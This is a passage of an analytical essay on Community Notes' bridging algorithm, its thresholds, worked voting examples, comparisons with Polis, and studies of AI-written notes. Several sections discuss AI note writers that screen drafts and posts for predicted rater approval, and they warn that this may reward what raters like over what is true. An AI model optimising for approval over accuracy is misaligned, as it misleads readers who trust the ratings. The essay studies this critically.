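An ordinary recommender system can use almost the same formula. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) explains that such a system would use the product of the factors to show people items close to their own position. Community Notes estimates that product mainly to exclude it from a note's score.

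Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It starts with arbitrary positions and adjusts all the numbers together to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors).

The last two terms are penalties that discourage extreme estimates based on a few ratings. The penalty on intercepts is five times as large as the one on factors. The algorithm therefore tends to attribute a note's approval to a shared viewpoint when that explains the approval about as well as general helpfulness does.

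Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version of this model to all the public data as of June 2026, which came to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. To check their method, they compared the note intercepts from an earlier, smaller fit with X's decisions. When a note X had published was paired with one it had classified as not helpful, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The note factor by itself didn't separate the two kinds of note. This confirms that the intercept largely determines X's decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions are good.

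The line also aligns with left and right in politics, according to 2026 work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that Andreou and Sirivianos cite. That work compared X's factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. So although the algorithm uses only ratings, the opposition it detects is at least partly political.

### What a note needs before X shows it

The main requirement is a note intercept of at least 0.40. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give −0.08 as the point at or below which a note counts as not helpful. Everything in between stays in a category called "Needs More Ratings", which X doesn't display. X has added several other conditions over the years:

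| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ratings per note | At least 5 |
| Note factor | Between −0.5 and 0.5, so that a strongly one-sided note fails whatever its intercept |
| Raters who count in the second round of scoring | At least 10 ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66 |
| Extra route to "not helpful" | At least 3 raters on each side, average helpfulness of 0.4 or less on each side, and 0.3 or less when the two sides are averaged |

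The helpfulness score in the third row measures how well a rater has identified notes that turn out to be helpful or unhelpful to people with different points of view. X's *Contributor scores* describes this as giving more weight to good raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. Both can be right, because the second round excludes some raters and then treats the rest alike.

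X (2025) documents another rule that comes closer to protecting an objection. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, and the algorithm estimates how likely each rater was to do so. If the tag is surprisingly common among people who seemed unlikely to use it, the note has to meet a higher threshold, and X may not show it even if it would otherwise have enough approval.

Community Notes runs several versions of the model side by side. One covers countries where the program is well established, another covers countries where it is newer, and others cover particular topics. The topic models skip the filter on raters because it would leave them with too few ratings. Meta initially built its own system using X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board.

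### Eighty raters against twenty

Suppose 100 people rate notes as helpful or not helpful. Eighty are in one camp and have a rater factor of +1, and 20 are in the other and have a factor of −1. Nobody is unusually generous or strict, so all the rater intercepts are zero. In the large camp, 90% of people rate Note A helpful, compared with 10% in the small camp. In each camp, 60% rate Note B helpful.

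A wins a simple count by 74 to 60. The algorithm, however, has to explain each note with a common part, which is the same for everybody (the global mean plus the note intercept), and a note factor, which counts in opposite directions for the two camps. For A this gives

0.9 = common part + note factor

0.1 = common part − note factor,

so the common part is 0.5 and the note factor is 0.4. For B the common part is 0.6 and the note factor is zero. If the global mean is 0.2, the note intercepts are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, and only B reaches the threshold. The penalties hardly change these values when a note has 100 ratings.

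These equations don't include the sizes of the camps, so a split of ninety-eight raters against two would produce the same result if each camp's approval rate stayed the same.

A third note, C, pleases everyone in the large camp and 20% of the small one.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the camp of 80 | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Approval in the camp of 20 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
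| Overall approval | 74% | 60% | 84% |
| Common part | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Note factor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The two approval rates multiplied | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

C has the same common part as B, and its note factor is below 0.5, so it meets the main requirements even though four fifths of the small camp reject it. Enthusiasm in one camp can make up for rejection in the other, as it can in an average. X tells contributors that notes require agreement between people who have sometimes disagreed, and C has some such agreement, from four people. X also requires a minimum of net helpful ratings, which might stop a note like this.

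The example also assumes that zero lies halfway between the camps. If zero instead lies at the average rater, the large camp is at +0.4 and the small camp is at −1.6. The camps are still 2 apart and A's note factor is still 0.4, but A's common part becomes 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.74. This equals A's share of the overall vote, and A now beats B by as much as it would under majority rule.

The ratings alone don't determine where zero falls on the line. Moving every rater along the line by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged if the note intercepts move to compensate, so the penalties determine the zero point. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when they average zero, which pulls the zero point towards the larger camp. The larger penalty on intercepts can pull it back, because it discourages high intercepts for notes that only one camp likes. Where the zero point ends up depends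 on the data. The formula therefore protects a small camp from being outnumbered only to the extent that the zero point is neutral between the camps.

### How Polis multiplies approval

Polis avoids this difficulty because it sorts people into separate groups rather than along a line. Participants write statements of up to 140 characters and can agree, disagree or pass on one another's, but they can't reply. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, reduces the table to a map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into opinion groups. Unlike Community Notes, it uses only the votes in that conversation, not people's past behaviour.

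It can then rank statements by what its developers call group-informed consensus, the product of the groups' approval rates. In the example, A scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. (The actual formula adjusts the rates slightly so that a handful of votes can't produce a 0 or a 1.) A group of 20 counts as much as a group of 80. Multiplication also penalizes notes like C more than the Community Notes formula does, and C scores 0.20, well below B. A statement that one group unanimously rejects scores close to zero, however much everyone else likes it.

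A group therefore has something like a veto, but only if the software identifies it as a group. If those 20 people are spread among larger clusters, their opposition only lowers those clusters' averages. Scores also depend on the number of groups, so they aren't comparable between conversations that have different numbers of them. A statement with 80% approval in each of five groups scores 0.33, less than B gets with 60% in each of two.

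### Principles for a language model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used this method in 2023 for Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which members of the American public chose rules for a chatbot. The developers selected statements by their scores, then removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the statements as instructions suitable for training. The participants did not vote on the finished list.

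Anthropic and its partner reported in 2024 that the resulting model showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and math tests. This is good evidence that principles chosen by the public can work. It is much weaker evidence for multiplying approval across groups, because they didn't train a third model on principles the same public chose by simple majority.

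### A Dutch complaint about Polis

In *Computing consensus*, an article in linguistic anthropology, Connor (2026) reports a complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. His association tried Polis once and gave it up. Polis had identified a consensus, but he saw "no substantive connections" between the statements in it, and he thinks people can reach consensus only by talking in person. Connor goes further and argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus", especially if it adds language models.

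The complaint comes from one person after one experiment. Connor found no other public criticism like it, though she found a lot of praise. Her analysis relies on media coverage and the developers' public statements, so it concerns what the developers mean by consensus more than what participants think of the results. Polis also doesn't prevent people from talking, and some of its supporters say it should supplement discussion, not replace it.

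De la Rive Box does have a point about how statements fit together, since a group can strongly approve of each statement without approving of the whole set. If 70% of a group approves each of three statements, the share that approves all three could be as low as 10%, because a different 30% may reject each one. The problem grows as the list gets longer. With 75 principles that each have 90% approval, every person could reject seven or eight of them, and nobody might accept the whole list. Neither the product nor the note intercept detects this, since both score one item at a time.

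This matters little for Community Notes, where each note stands alone beneath a post, but it matters more for a constitution or a policy, whose parts are adopted together. The obvious remedy is to ask participants whether they approve of the finished list as a whole, and to measure approval separately in each group.

### Evidence that bridging works

Community Notes has an advantage over group statements as a test case because many notes make factual claims that outsiders can check. It has also run at a large scale for several years.

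In 2022, Twitter estimated from internal data that people who saw notes were on average 15–35% less likely to like or retweet a post than people who saw the post alone. It also found no significant difference between supporters of different parties in how informative they considered the notes, which is what a bridging rule should produce. But Twitter was assessing its own product, and it compared posts with notes to posts without them. To attribute the results to the bridging rule, one would have to compare the notes it selected with those a majority vote would have selected.

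Later research by outsiders is consistent with this. Chuai and colleagues summarize studies in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts and led some posters to delete them, and in which people trusted the notes more than professional fact-checks. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 experiment by Allen and colleagues in which a small but politically balanced crowd matched the accuracy of professional fact-checkers on contested political news. This supports the reasoning behind bridging quite directly, but the researchers balanced their crowd themselves, while Community Notes has to estimate the balance from whoever participates.

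Raters also seem to respond to sources. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) found that a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, which would raise a 50% chance of approval to 70%. Links to highly biased sources, whether left or right, made approval less likely. Note writers who want a high score therefore have a reason to cite sources that both camps respect. This is a better incentive than most agreement scores provide, although a respected source can still be wrong or irrelevant.

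### What contributors did after the switch

Bertani and colleagues examined whether the new rule changed people's behaviour as well as the selection of notes. They compared English-language notes and ratings from July 2021 to February 2022, under majority rule, with those from March to September 2022. Contributors learned from a banner in the rating interface that majority rule no longer applied.

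The researchers fitted the bridging model to both periods. Raters and notes formed two distinct camps in the first period, and the division was weaker in the second. It faded gradually over several months, which is consistent with people adapting to a new incentive. General approval of notes hardly changed.

They then mapped who rated whose notes positively or negatively, without using the model's estimates.

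| | Majority rule | Bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Negative relationships between raters and authors | 32% | 39% |
| Alignment (how cleanly contributors split into two hostile camps) | 0.740 | 0.649 |

Alignment is 1 if every relationship within a camp is positive and every relationship between camps is negative. It is 0 if the relationships fit this pattern no better than they would with their signs randomly shuffled. Contributors criticised one another more after the switch, but less of the criticism followed the division between the camps. This is encouraging because people who judge notes on their merits should sometimes reject notes from their own side.

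Part of the change came from newcomers. The number of people who submitted ratings rose from 6,155 to 12,813 between the periods, although filters kept the number whose ratings counted at about 2,200. Among contributors active in both periods, rater positions shifted about 70% as much as in the full sample, and note positions about half as much. The shift was still statistically significant, so existing contributors apparently changed how they rated.

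Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without a control group. For example, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the switch. Contributors' usual camps may have divided differently over this new topic, but the study didn't examine topics.

New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match a note's eventual status, and this incentive to rate with the crowd further complicates the result. Bertani and colleagues suggest that it could explain the increase in criticism, because pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking that a source supports a note. It could also explain some of the decline in polarization, because a rater who expects a note from her own side to fail has a reason to reject it even if she likes it. As with the charity groups whose members could gain by matching, less visible disagreement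 may mean that people changed their minds or that they learned which answers are rewarded.

The study's discussion describes the notes written after the switch as more helpful, but the evidence for this is weak. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The researchers also drew the notes at random, whether or not Twitter had classified them as helpful, so even a clear improvement would have shown only that people wrote better notes after the switch, not that bridging chose better ones. A better test would have outsiders judge notes on which the two rules disagree, such as A and B in the example, without knowing which rule preferred which.

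### Notes written by AI

Such a test would be more useful now that AI systems write notes too. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a report from an American think tank, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Of the AI notes, 18.0% reached helpful status, more than double the rate for notes by people, so AI systems wrote more than 13% of the notes with that status.

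This could mean that the notes are better, since a model can search for sources faster than a volunteer and may write more neutrally. The AI accounts may also have picked easier posts. But both the notes and X's past decisions are public, so a developer can train a system to predict which drafts will get a high intercept and submit only those. This is the same kind of search the Habermas Machine runs on its drafts, with approval across camps as the target. A bridging score makes it harder to succeed by pleasing one side, but the winning drafts may still be better at earning approval than at being right.

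## What does bridging-based ranking leave unresolved in Community Notes?

X shows roughly one in ten of the notes that contributors write. According to R Street, it showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026, which works out to about 9.6% of all notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that the share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The number of notes shown has grown since then, largely because contributors now include AI systems. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are X's Community Notes team, report that X showed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

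### Most notes never get a verdict

A low rate isn't bad in itself, since many notes deserve to stay hidden. But most hidden notes never got a verdict from raters, rather than being rejected. Among notes that did get a verdict, R Street found that 68.5% of human notes and 88.8% of AI notes succeeded. These figures imply that about 87% of all human notes and 80% of all AI notes never got one.

Some undecided notes are short of ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% have fewer than ten, which is in effect the minimum for helpful status. Others have plenty of ratings, but their support comes mostly from one side, so X holds them back even if most raters like them. R Street thinks X could nearly double the number of notes on display by directing raters to notes by writers with good records. That assumes undecided notes would succeed about as often as decided ones, which is doubtful because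 the decided notes have already attracted raters from both sides.

Verdicts also take time. R Street found a median of about six hours for both human and AI notes, while Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. The two figures may not conflict, because a few very slow notes can pull an average far above the median. Both count from when someone writes the note, and the post may already be hours old by then. Half the posts in the largest feed that X offers to AI writers were more than three hours old when they got there. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a four-year review, concludes that such delays limit the overall effect of notes on engagement with misleading posts.

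Writers also seem to be discouraged when their notes aren't published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compares writers whose notes fell just above and just below the publication threshold, and finds that getting a note published leads people to write more. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of new writers in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of new writers in late 2024.

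### Do accurate notes fail because they divide people?

Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by subject using keywords, and the rates differ a lot.

| Subject | Share of notes X published | Average distance from the political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
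| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The last column is the average size of the note factor, which measures how one-sided a note's support is. The table doesn't show that accurate notes fail, because partisan subjects may attract worse notes, in which case the rule is working as intended.

Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025) covers 13 countries and attributes the problem to the design itself. The formula does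 work as they describe, since Note A in the earlier example, which 90% of one camp and 10% of the other found helpful, gets the same score whether it is true or false.

Raters' incentives may add to the problem. X gives contributors a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that notes on controversial content became less likely to reach helpful status after X introduced the score. The paper argues that this kind of system pushes raters in the minority towards the majority view, and favours weighting raters by their demonstrated reliability instead. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the news.

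Some human notes on political subjects probably fail because of how people write them, not just because the subject is divisive. The best evidence for this comes from R Street's data, in which 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The AI accounts may have picked easier political posts, which could explain part of the gap.

X could also reply that it has to hide divisive notes to keep users' trust. ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, and that the features behind this trust also limit the system on polarizing content. If X showed notes that one camp objected to, that camp might stop believing the other notes too. I think this is a reasonable defence of the rule, but not of relying on it alone, because a platform that hides divisive notes still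 needs another way to correct a false claim about an election.

### A second line of disagreement

Two people can vote for the same party and disagree about whether to believe a health agency. Community Notes places each rater on a single dimension, which mostly reflects left and right, so it can't represent both their shared politics and their disagreement about the agency. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos added a second dimension and used the ratings to estimate where every rater and note fell on both. They hid 2% of the ratings, then checked how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted them.

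| Viewpoint dimensions | Typical error on hidden ratings (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second dimension cuts the error by 6%, about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos also shuffled the ratings at random and refitted the two-dimensional model. It predicted the hidden ratings no better than a model without dimensions, so the improvement on the real data doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust.

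They then left out all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other subjects, and used these positions to predict how the same people would rate the omitted notes. For both subjects, the second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did. A rater's position on the second dimension therefore helps predict her ratings on subjects that were not used to estimate it.

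Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it and notes on immigration lie near the middle. This interpretation is tentative because nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and part of the dimension may reflect region or language. The dimension that carried over between subjects also only loosely matches the one in the main analysis.

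To see why this could matter, suppose a note gets the following approval from four groups of equal size.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust institutions | 90% | 90% |
| Distrust institutions | 30% | 30% |

On a left-right line, the note passes with 60% approval on each side, like Note B in the earlier example. But 70% of the people who distrust institutions rejected it. Adding a second dimension to the model would reveal this split without changing the outcome, because the shared component of approval across all four groups would still be 0.6. To change the outcome, X would have to change the rule as well as the model.

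In the real data, notes like this usually don't pass. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divide left from right. X published 71.5% of those that divide raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divide them most. The most divisive notes had lower note intercepts whether the model had one dimension or two, so a two-dimensional model wouldn't publish them under the present rule either. Some may just be less helpful. But the one-dimensional model loses the information that raters at one end of the second dimension like them.

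It isn't obvious how X should use the second dimension. Requiring agreement on both dimensions would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement on either would publish notes that left and right dispute. Under the current rule, among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5% of those that united left and right but split people on the second dimension, and only 0.45% of those that united people on the second dimension but split left and right.

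### A few people cast most of the ratings

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million contributors up to December 2025. A fifth of the contributors cast about four fifths of the ratings. The most active ones were also more politically polarized than the rest, and they repeatedly rated notes on posts by the same authors. When Nudo and colleagues reran X's open-source algorithm without some of these contributors, a substantially different set of notes reached helpful status. They conclude that a few dozen very active users often decide whether a note appears.

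Some of this is less alarming than it sounds. A small minority of users usually accounts for most activity on social media, and any system with a cut-off will have some notes so close to it that a few ratings can decide their status. Polarized raters are even useful to a bridging system, because it is informative when someone who normally rejects the other side's notes approves one.

The greater problem is that raters choose what to rate. If the most active raters in one camp mainly rate notes on posts by politicians they dislike, those notes are rated by an unrepresentative sample of that camp. The algorithm can correct for which camp a rater belongs to, but not for the absence of the camp's more moderate members. Heavy raters also have the most influence on where the algorithm draws the line between the camps. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the most active 1% of raters cast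 23.1% of the ratings.

Small languages have the opposite difficulty, because few people rate their notes. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in the same data were in Greek script. Their median number of ratings was 19, compared with 37 for notes in general, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. The rule therefore doesn't seem to treat Greek notes unfairly, but they don't get enough raters. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment. A bridging algorithm also does nothing about omission, as Stewart and colleagues point out, so false posts in a language with no volunteers get no notes.

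### Simulations in which the right answer is known

Researchers can't tell from real ratings how many helpful notes X wrongly hides, because there is no independent list of helpful notes. Truong and colleagues therefore invented notes and raters with known characteristics, generated ratings from them, and ran X's algorithm on those ratings.

| | Everyone rates every note | Ratings as sparse as on X |
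|---|---|---|
| Notes | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Raters | 2,000 | 10,750 |
| Average ratings per note | 2,000 | about 92 |
| Helpful notes that stay hidden | 1.3% | above 40% in every version |
| Published notes that aren't helpful | 7.0% | up to almost 80% |

The results were worst for certain populations of raters and notes. When raters differed greatly in how generous they were, more than 80% of helpful notes stayed hidden, and when the notes were highly polarized, most of those published were unhelpful.

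The jump from 1.3% to 40% shouldn't be attributed entirely to sparse ratings, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways. For example, the notes in the larger one vary twice as much in helpfulness. Still, there is good reason to expect sparse ratings to hide notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that the penalty on note intercepts affects notes with few ratings most, so a note with ten good ratings scores lower than one with a thousand equally good ones.

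This is a sensible precaution against publishing a note because a handful of people liked it. Somebody who thinks a false note does more harm than a missing one might accept a high rate of hidden notes. But the simulations suggest that the precaution doesn't reliably keep out unhelpful notes, which could also make up a high share of those published. Whether this holds on X depends on how closely the simulated contributors resemble real ones. The simulations also assume that each note has a true level of helpfulness that raters can perceive.

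Truong and colleagues also found that a fairly small minority of dishonest raters could keep helpful notes hidden. X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with a note's eventual verdict, but dishonest raters help form that verdict, so the filter gets less reliable as their number grows. The finding demonstrates a weakness in the design, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits it, and X can change its defences.

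### What "helpful" leaves out

When raters judge a note, they can tick reasons for their verdict. Besides the note's accuracy, they can praise its sources, clarity or neutral wording, or say that the post didn't need a note. A correct note about an obvious joke may fail for that last reason.

Notes seem to be accurate on COVID and vaccines, the subject with the best evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on that subject were entirely accurate. If that holds for other subjects, helpful status is decent evidence that a note is right. But many accurate election notes failed to get that status, so lacking it is very weak evidence that a note is wrong.

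A note that raters across the political spectrum find helpful may still be unacceptable to the people it concerns, who may not be among the raters. Suppose a post complains that wheelchair users can't board trains at a certain station, and a note replies, with a link to the operator's website, that the station has lifts. Contributors on the left and right may both find this helpful. A wheelchair user who knows that the lifts have been broken since March can rate the note too, if she has joined the programme, but her rating counts no more than anybody else's. The algorithm compares people with different rating histories, but the relevant difference here is whether they use the lifts.

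Agreement on each note doesn't guarantee that people will accept the overall result, either. Nudo and colleagues cite research in which contributors flagged Republicans' posts as misleading significantly more often than Democrats' posts, which neither rater bias nor the make-up of the user base could explain alone. A Republican might find every one of those notes fair and still object to the overall pattern, which contributors can't rate. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether a system meant to deal with disinformation should aim for consensus at all. I think consensus is a good way to decide which corrections a platform can attach to people's posts without losing their trust, but a poor way to decide which claims are false.

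### AI writers that aim for the score

Since September 2025, X has let anyone use an AI system to write notes if the system passes X's quality checks. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes on display each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026).

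The largest is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Miller and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the system drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. The developers trained one of them further on what people had found helpful in the past.
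3. Another model picks the best draft from each version, judging whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
4. Several "rejectors" filter the drafts. One predicts whether contributors will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the sources.
5. After submission, a model looks at the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

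Predicted approval across viewpoints thus guides almost every step, and X rewards successful AI writers with a larger daily quota of notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500.

Six drafts is a small search for best-of-*n* selection, so there is little reason to expect strange wording that only a large search would find. The system selects more heavily among posts. In June, 682,889 posts passed through the largest feed. The first model kept 116,649 of them, the Grok models wrote drafts for 76,787, the rejectors let through notes on 8,981, and 946 got a helpful note. Most of the dropped posts were probably harmless or too obscure to attract raters. But a system that learns which posts end up with helpful notes will also learn that posts about Gaza or immigration seldom do, and may stop selecting them. Miller and colleagues found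 that the first model reduced the feed's coverage of posts with a successful human note from 73.4% to 55.8%, so it does skip some posts whose notes raters could agree on.

Early deletion has a similar effect. If the first few raters dislike a note, it may be deleted before people who would have approved of it see it. But both kinds of selection save volunteers' time. The Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the notes on display, which leaves more ratings for other writers' notes.

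AI notes don't seem to have driven human contributors away so far. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable up to March 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors saw no need to propose an alternative, but the AI may also have posted its notes before people could write their own. Having a note published encourages people to keep writing, so volunteers who find that AI has already covered their post may gradually lose interest.

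### How raters respond to AI notes

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is a field test by Li and Bakker. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on X. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. They instructed the AI writer to look for sources across the political spectrum so that both sides could accept its notes.

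| Reason ticked by raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The first two rows cover ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the others cover "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". People who criticised a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether a machine or a person had written it, since the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The AI notes' clearest advantages were in sourcing and tone, the qualities raters can judge most quickly. The AI's sources also scored higher for factual reporting in outside ratings of news sites (3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5). The AI notes were longer and harder to read, and they sometimes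 corrected jokes.

Li and Bakker report that the AI notes did better than human notes with raters across the political spectrum, but by very uneven margins. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. In another version of the model, the AI notes do worse than human notes among raters far enough to the right. This matters for a bridging system because, as the example of Note C showed, strong support from one side can make up for weak support from the other.

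When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. This modest lead is similar to the Habermas Machine's 56% against human mediators.

The field test also helps explain R Street's finding that AI notes reach helpful status twice as often as human ones. On Li and Bakker's posts, human notes succeeded more often (18.0%) than AI notes (13.1%). The AI was at a disadvantage because X showed it a post only after users had asked for a note, so its note usually came second and got fewer ratings. But the human success rate on these posts was also twice the 8.9% that R Street found for human notes in general. The posts that AI writers work on therefore seem to be easier, and part of the higher success rate R Street found for AI notes probably comes from the posts rather than the writing.

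Defenders of AI notes stress that people still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), whose authors include members of X's team, argues that trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who drafts them. This is a good answer to the worry that a company's model will dictate what counts as true, but it is less convincing as a guarantee of accuracy. Raters can see at a glance that a note is polite and cites Reuters, but they have to open the article to find out whether it supports the note's claim. The more thoroughly an AI writer screens its drafts for features that raters like, the less we can infer from a good rating about anything else. The paper treats it as an open question whether language models can consistently write accurate notes that are well received across perspectives.

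### Merging notes and revising them

*Supernotes* (2024) describes a system in which a language model merges the existing notes on a post into one candidate note, and a second prompt is used to check whether the candidate follows a given principle of good fact-checking. The merging prompt sets the goal to "maximise consensus among diversely opinionated note-raters" and includes instructions to cite good sources, avoid argumentative language, add no new facts, and stay within 280 characters.

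The ban on new facts keeps a merged note from inventing claims, but the note can still leave claims out. If three notes say that a photograph is old, and one adds that the politician who posted it had been told so, the merged note will probably say the photograph is old but may well drop the claim about the politician, which is the part that divides people. It would still be a good note about the photograph, but because it is supposed to replace all the others, the missing claim wouldn't appear anywhere. Comparing merged notes with their originals, claim by claim, would show how often this happens.

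X's collaborative notes, which began in February 2026, give people more say over the text. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it, much as the Habermas Machine revises a statement after critiques. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions up to May 2026. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether the post should have a note. Revision made the notes more helpful on average, with the largest gains coming from suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. So in this system, objecting to a note's substance raises its approval across viewpoints more than softening its wording does, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that optimizing for consensus must produce blandness.

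Collaborative notes reach helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and they take longer to get a verdict. Most are on posts that have no other notes. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a key bottleneck.

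## Does the agreement last, and do people act on it?

A note on X is useful as soon as people read it under a misleading post. A group statement on speed limits is much less useful if residents have changed their minds by the time the council puts up the signs, or if they still endorse it but drive as fast as before. Agreement therefore also needs durability (it is still there weeks or months later) and follow-through (people act on it, especially when that means giving something up), which a rating at the end of a session doesn't measure.

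In the Habermas Machine trials, Tessler and colleagues surveyed participants' positions immediately before and after each session of about an hour. Their virtual citizens' assembly met three times, a week apart, in April and May 2023. The share of members who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit stayed the same. These shifts are fairly large, but the surveys don't show what the same people thought that summer. An assembly that meets weekly could at least test durability over a short period by repeating the first week's questions in the last week.

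In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say it is still an empirical question whether people need trust, empathy and reciprocity to accept a proposal in the long term and carry it out. They think a policy that everybody supports in principle may fail in practice if participants don't trust each other. For example, a resident might keep to 20 mph only while she believes her neighbours do, and she has little reason to believe it if she never meets them during the procedure. They also ask whether people would still take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the result.

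### A year after America in One Room

The best evidence on how long agreement lasts comes from deliberative polls, which existed long before AI mediation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Participants don't have to agree on anything, so these polls provide direct evidence of how long changes of opinion last, but only indirect evidence of how long a consensus would last.

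America in One Room brought 523 registered US voters to a Dallas hotel to deliberate for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without deliberating. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) focuses on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. Over the weekend, the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of them. The researchers also combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They repeated the questions ten months later, and 491 of the participants (94%) answered again.

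| Issue area | Change in score over the weekend | Change still there after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
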